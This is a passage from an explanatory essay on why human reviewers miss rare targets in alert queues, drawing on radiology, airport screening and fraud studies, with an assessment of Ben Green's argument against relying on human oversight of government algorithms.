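*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage-screening research, reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer of the objects in each picture and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also require stronger evidence before they report a target, which is partly reasonable. Suppose a faint mark on a mammogram is three times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. If half of the women screened have cancer, a woman with the mark has a 75% chance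 of having it. If only 1% do, her chance is about 3%. A radiologist who ignores the mark when 1% have cancer will usually be right, but she should still order a follow-up test if missing a cancer is more than 33 times as bad as an unnecessary test.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists at a US hospital during their normal work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the cases that 14 specialists were reading. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Later, six of the same specialists read all 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours.

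| | During normal work, about 1% with cancer | Test session, 50% with cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers during normal work. In the test session, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The signs were therefore visible, though not always easy to see. The difference in healthy cases flagged was not statistically significant.

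The two settings differed in other ways besides how common cancer was. In the test session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient would have a biopsy if they flagged a healthy case, which may have made them more willing to report cancer. Evans and colleagues reply that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They also say they couldn't run a cleaner comparison because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

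In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that trained screeners also missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect in radiologists or novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

### The low-prevalence effect in an alert queue

For a reviewer who sees only alerts, the relevant prevalence is the alerts' precision rather than the base rate. In the first payment example, precision was 7.4% and the base rate was 0.1%, so the filter makes her search easier as well as shorter. At the schools that used Omnilert, fewer than 1% of alerts required a call to the police, so reviewers there were looking for rare events, much as the radiologists in the clinic were.

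This is another drawback of lowering the threshold. The bank with 20 analysts had 3,500 frauds among its alerts, at a precision of 15%. With 46 analysts and a lower threshold, it had 5,000, at 9.2%. If analysts missed 20% of these frauds in both cases, the larger team would stop 1,200 more. If they missed 25% at the lower precision, it would stop only 950 more. These miss rates are invented, but any such increase makes the extra alerts less valuable than in the calculation with fixed accuracy.

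Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which people searched pictures, so it applies most directly to camera alerts. An anti-money-laundering analyst reads account records and can look things up, which gives her more chances to notice a problem. But she can also stop reading early, especially after a run of false alarms.

When nearly all of a system's alerts are correct, reviewers could become less ready to doubt them. Only about 1% of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition alerts were false, so an officer there might see dozens of genuine matches before a false one like Shaun Thompson's.

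Average precision can also hide very rare types of case. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a phone game based on airport screening found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A fraud team could likewise get good at spotting stolen cards but miss an unusual scam that comes up twice a year.

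### Adding known cases to the queue

If people miss rare targets because they are rare, a company could add test cases to make the targets seem more common. Airports in many countries already do this. Their software adds a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then displays a message afterwards that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take extra training.

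Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether extra trials with feedback help people find rare targets. They asked 102 students to search for the letter T among Ls, with a T in one in ten ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials with feedback to 250 ordinary ones, the students found significantly more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

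In later experiments in the same paper, the students had to look for both Ts and Os, and the extra trials helped mainly with whichever letter appeared in them more often. The benefit seemed to come from making that letter feel more common, not just from the feedback. Test cases copied from last year's frauds might therefore help analysts find similar frauds but do little to help them find new kinds.

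Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven remedies. Only one, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped people find more rare targets, and it also caused more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding test cases did not make screening more sensitive than having two people read each case. Using two readers is expensive, however, and Becker and colleagues note that experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect.

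Test cases use review capacity too. To raise the share of fraud in its queue from 15% to 20%, the bank with 20 analysts would have to add about 1,450 known frauds a month. The analysts have enough spare time to review about 700 of these. The others would displace 750 of the lowest-ranked alerts, which contain nearly 40 real frauds. The bank would still catch more real fraud overall if the tests led analysts to catch just over 1% more of the remaining frauds. That seems achievable if the tests work at all on this kind of material, though inventing 1,450 believable applications every month would also take work.

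A smaller number of tests can still measure how a team is doing, and Evans and colleagues suggest using their method for this. Measuring individuals this way is harder. Each radiologist saw only about eight of the 100 test cases, far too few to tell a careless reader from an unlucky one.

### Time, attention and supervision

People make more mistakes under time pressure when they compare a face with an identity photograph, a task much like checking a facial recognition alert. But giving them more time doesn't always solve the problem. Becker and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people had to wait before answering, or were shown which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at. Neither method eliminated the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Letting people change their last answer worked better in another laboratory experiment,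 where they caught some of their own mistakes. An analyst might therefore benefit from a button that reopens the alert she has just closed.

Attention may matter more than speed. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked how often the minds of 60 members of the public wandered as they searched for rare or common targets. If mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets, as they conclude, a long queue of false alarms does harm partly because it is boring, and shorter shifts or more varied work could help more than a few extra seconds per alert. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that the Chinese loan officers did worse at peak hours and just before dinner.

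Supervision and rewards have had modest effects in experiments. Becker and colleagues found that video recording people as they searched improved their detection of targets overall, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets improved people's ability to find the rare ones, though prevalence influenced people more than reward did. A company could apply this by giving analysts more credit for catching an unusual fraud than a common one.

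These experiments measured how well people searched, not how willing they were to disagree with software. Making reviewers answer for their decisions could have a different effect if managers question only overrides. Allegheny County's rule that a supervisor must approve closing a high-risk call made workers follow the tool more often, but it would have that effect whether the tool was right or wrong. Green lists supervisor approval for overrides among the mechanisms researchers still need to evaluate.

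The employer controls most of these conditions, but Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes the software's maker responsible for making people aware of automation bias. The maker can't give a bank's underwriters more time for each file, though it can show them a warning. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises placing this duty on the maker because workload, motivation and the organisation of the work also contribute to the bias.

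### Judging the case before seeing the score

A reviewer who sees the score first may interpret everything else in light of it. One remedy is to show her the score only after she has made a provisional decision. Green cites two studies in which this improved decisions, including one of his own with Yiling Chen, and calls it a promising direction. If her decision differs from the software's, she also has a clear reason to recheck the case.

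This suits judges and hotline workers, who see every case. In an alert queue, however, the reviewer knows that the software has flagged the case, as the Dutch officials did even though they never saw the score. A company could hide which cases were flagged by mixing in others that raised no alert. But if half of the payment analyst's queue were such cases, the share of fraud in it would fall from 7.4% to less than 4%, which could make her miss more of the fraud.

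Deciding first also takes longer, because the reviewer has to work through the whole case. People may do this anyway. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants overseeing an AI system that graded tests mostly began by grading every test themselves and comparing the results. They later proposed focusing on tests where they expected the AI to do worse, such as those with very high or very low marks or unusual answers. That would save time, but they would miss errors in tests they had not thought to check.

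### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Of the 41 government policies in Green's survey, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress that people keep discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches fail because people can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies shift blame from agency leaders to staff.

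His first premise is that people can't reliably correct algorithms. He cites experiments in which people struggled to judge whether a prediction was accurate and usually made the result worse when they departed from it. He adds that agencies often adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

The meta-analysis supports Green where software performs better than people, but not where people perform better. The hotline workers who investigated families despite wrongly low scores are also evidence against a general claim that people can't catch errors. Green mentions that study but gives more weight to contrary results. Unlike many laboratory participants, those workers had other records to check. A fairer version of his premise is that people are poor at correcting software when they have no other source of information.

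Average accuracy is also an incomplete test of oversight, because it treats all errors as equally serious. Suppose a reviewer corrects three of the software's errors in every 100 decisions but introduces four of her own, which lowers overall accuracy. If each error she corrects would have put an innocent person in jail, and each one she introduces delays someone by an hour, most people would still want her to review the decisions.

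Green's second premise is that oversight gives a false sense of security. His main example is a case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk tool called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a tool that may not change any decision has no purpose. His argument also fits the British welfare department, which has defended its fraud model on the grounds that staff make the final decision.

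These examples show that officials use human review to justify software, but not that they would have rejected the software otherwise. Without the promise of review, the Wisconsin court might have banned the tool, or it might have accepted it for another reason. Laboratory experiments on reviewers can't settle this, because it depends on what agencies and courts would do.

Finally, Green argues that some tools, such as facial recognition and predictive policing, would be unacceptable even with perfect reviewers, because a tool can be unjust when it works correctly. Someone who thinks the police should not scan faces in the street will still object if officers correct the false matches. Because this argument is about values, evidence about reviewers' accuracy can't refute it, but the argument applies only to people who already object to the tool's purpose.

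### Compared with what?

Imperfect reviewers may still be better than letting the software decide or not screening at all. The payment example shows how they can be. Suppose the analysts are only as accurate as the radiologists were at work, missing 30% of the frauds and wrongly declining 20% of the honest payments they see. A missed fraud costs $500, a wrong decline $100 and a review $5.

| What happens to the 1,079 alerts | Frauds stopped | Honest payments declined | Net gain over no screening |
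| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No screening, approve all | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Software declines all | 80 | 999 | −$59,900 |
| Analysts review all | 56 | about 200 | about $2,600 |

Even these analysts are worth having, but only by a small margin. The second row also understates how well the software could do alone, because a company that removed its analysts would raise the threshold and decline only the most suspicious payments. Automation might then do better than the analysts. A useful comparison would use the best threshold for each arrangement.

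The reply isn't a full answer to Green, because he doesn't want to let algorithms decide alone. Before an agency adopts a tool, he would require the agency to show that the tool is suitable for the decision and that staff can oversee it. A democratically accountable body, or the public through a formal consultation, would then have to approve it. When decisions need little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, he accepts that software should make most of them, and warns that too much human involvement could make them worse.

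When the case for a tool is uncertain, Green would by default have people decide without it. That is possible at a child-abuse hotline, which has to consider every call anyway. A company handling 100,000 payments a day can't have people review them all, so it would have to choose between software and no screening. Green writes about government, but tax agencies face much the same problem with refunds.

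He suggests testing first with members of the public in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use the tool. The results for crowdworkers in the 2026 analysis are a reason not to reject a tool after the first stage alone. A good test of an alert system would also need the same share of correct alerts that staff will see at work. If half of the test cases are real frauds, as in Feedzai's first experiment with fraud analysts, reviewers may look much more vigilant than they will be when nine alerts in ten are false.
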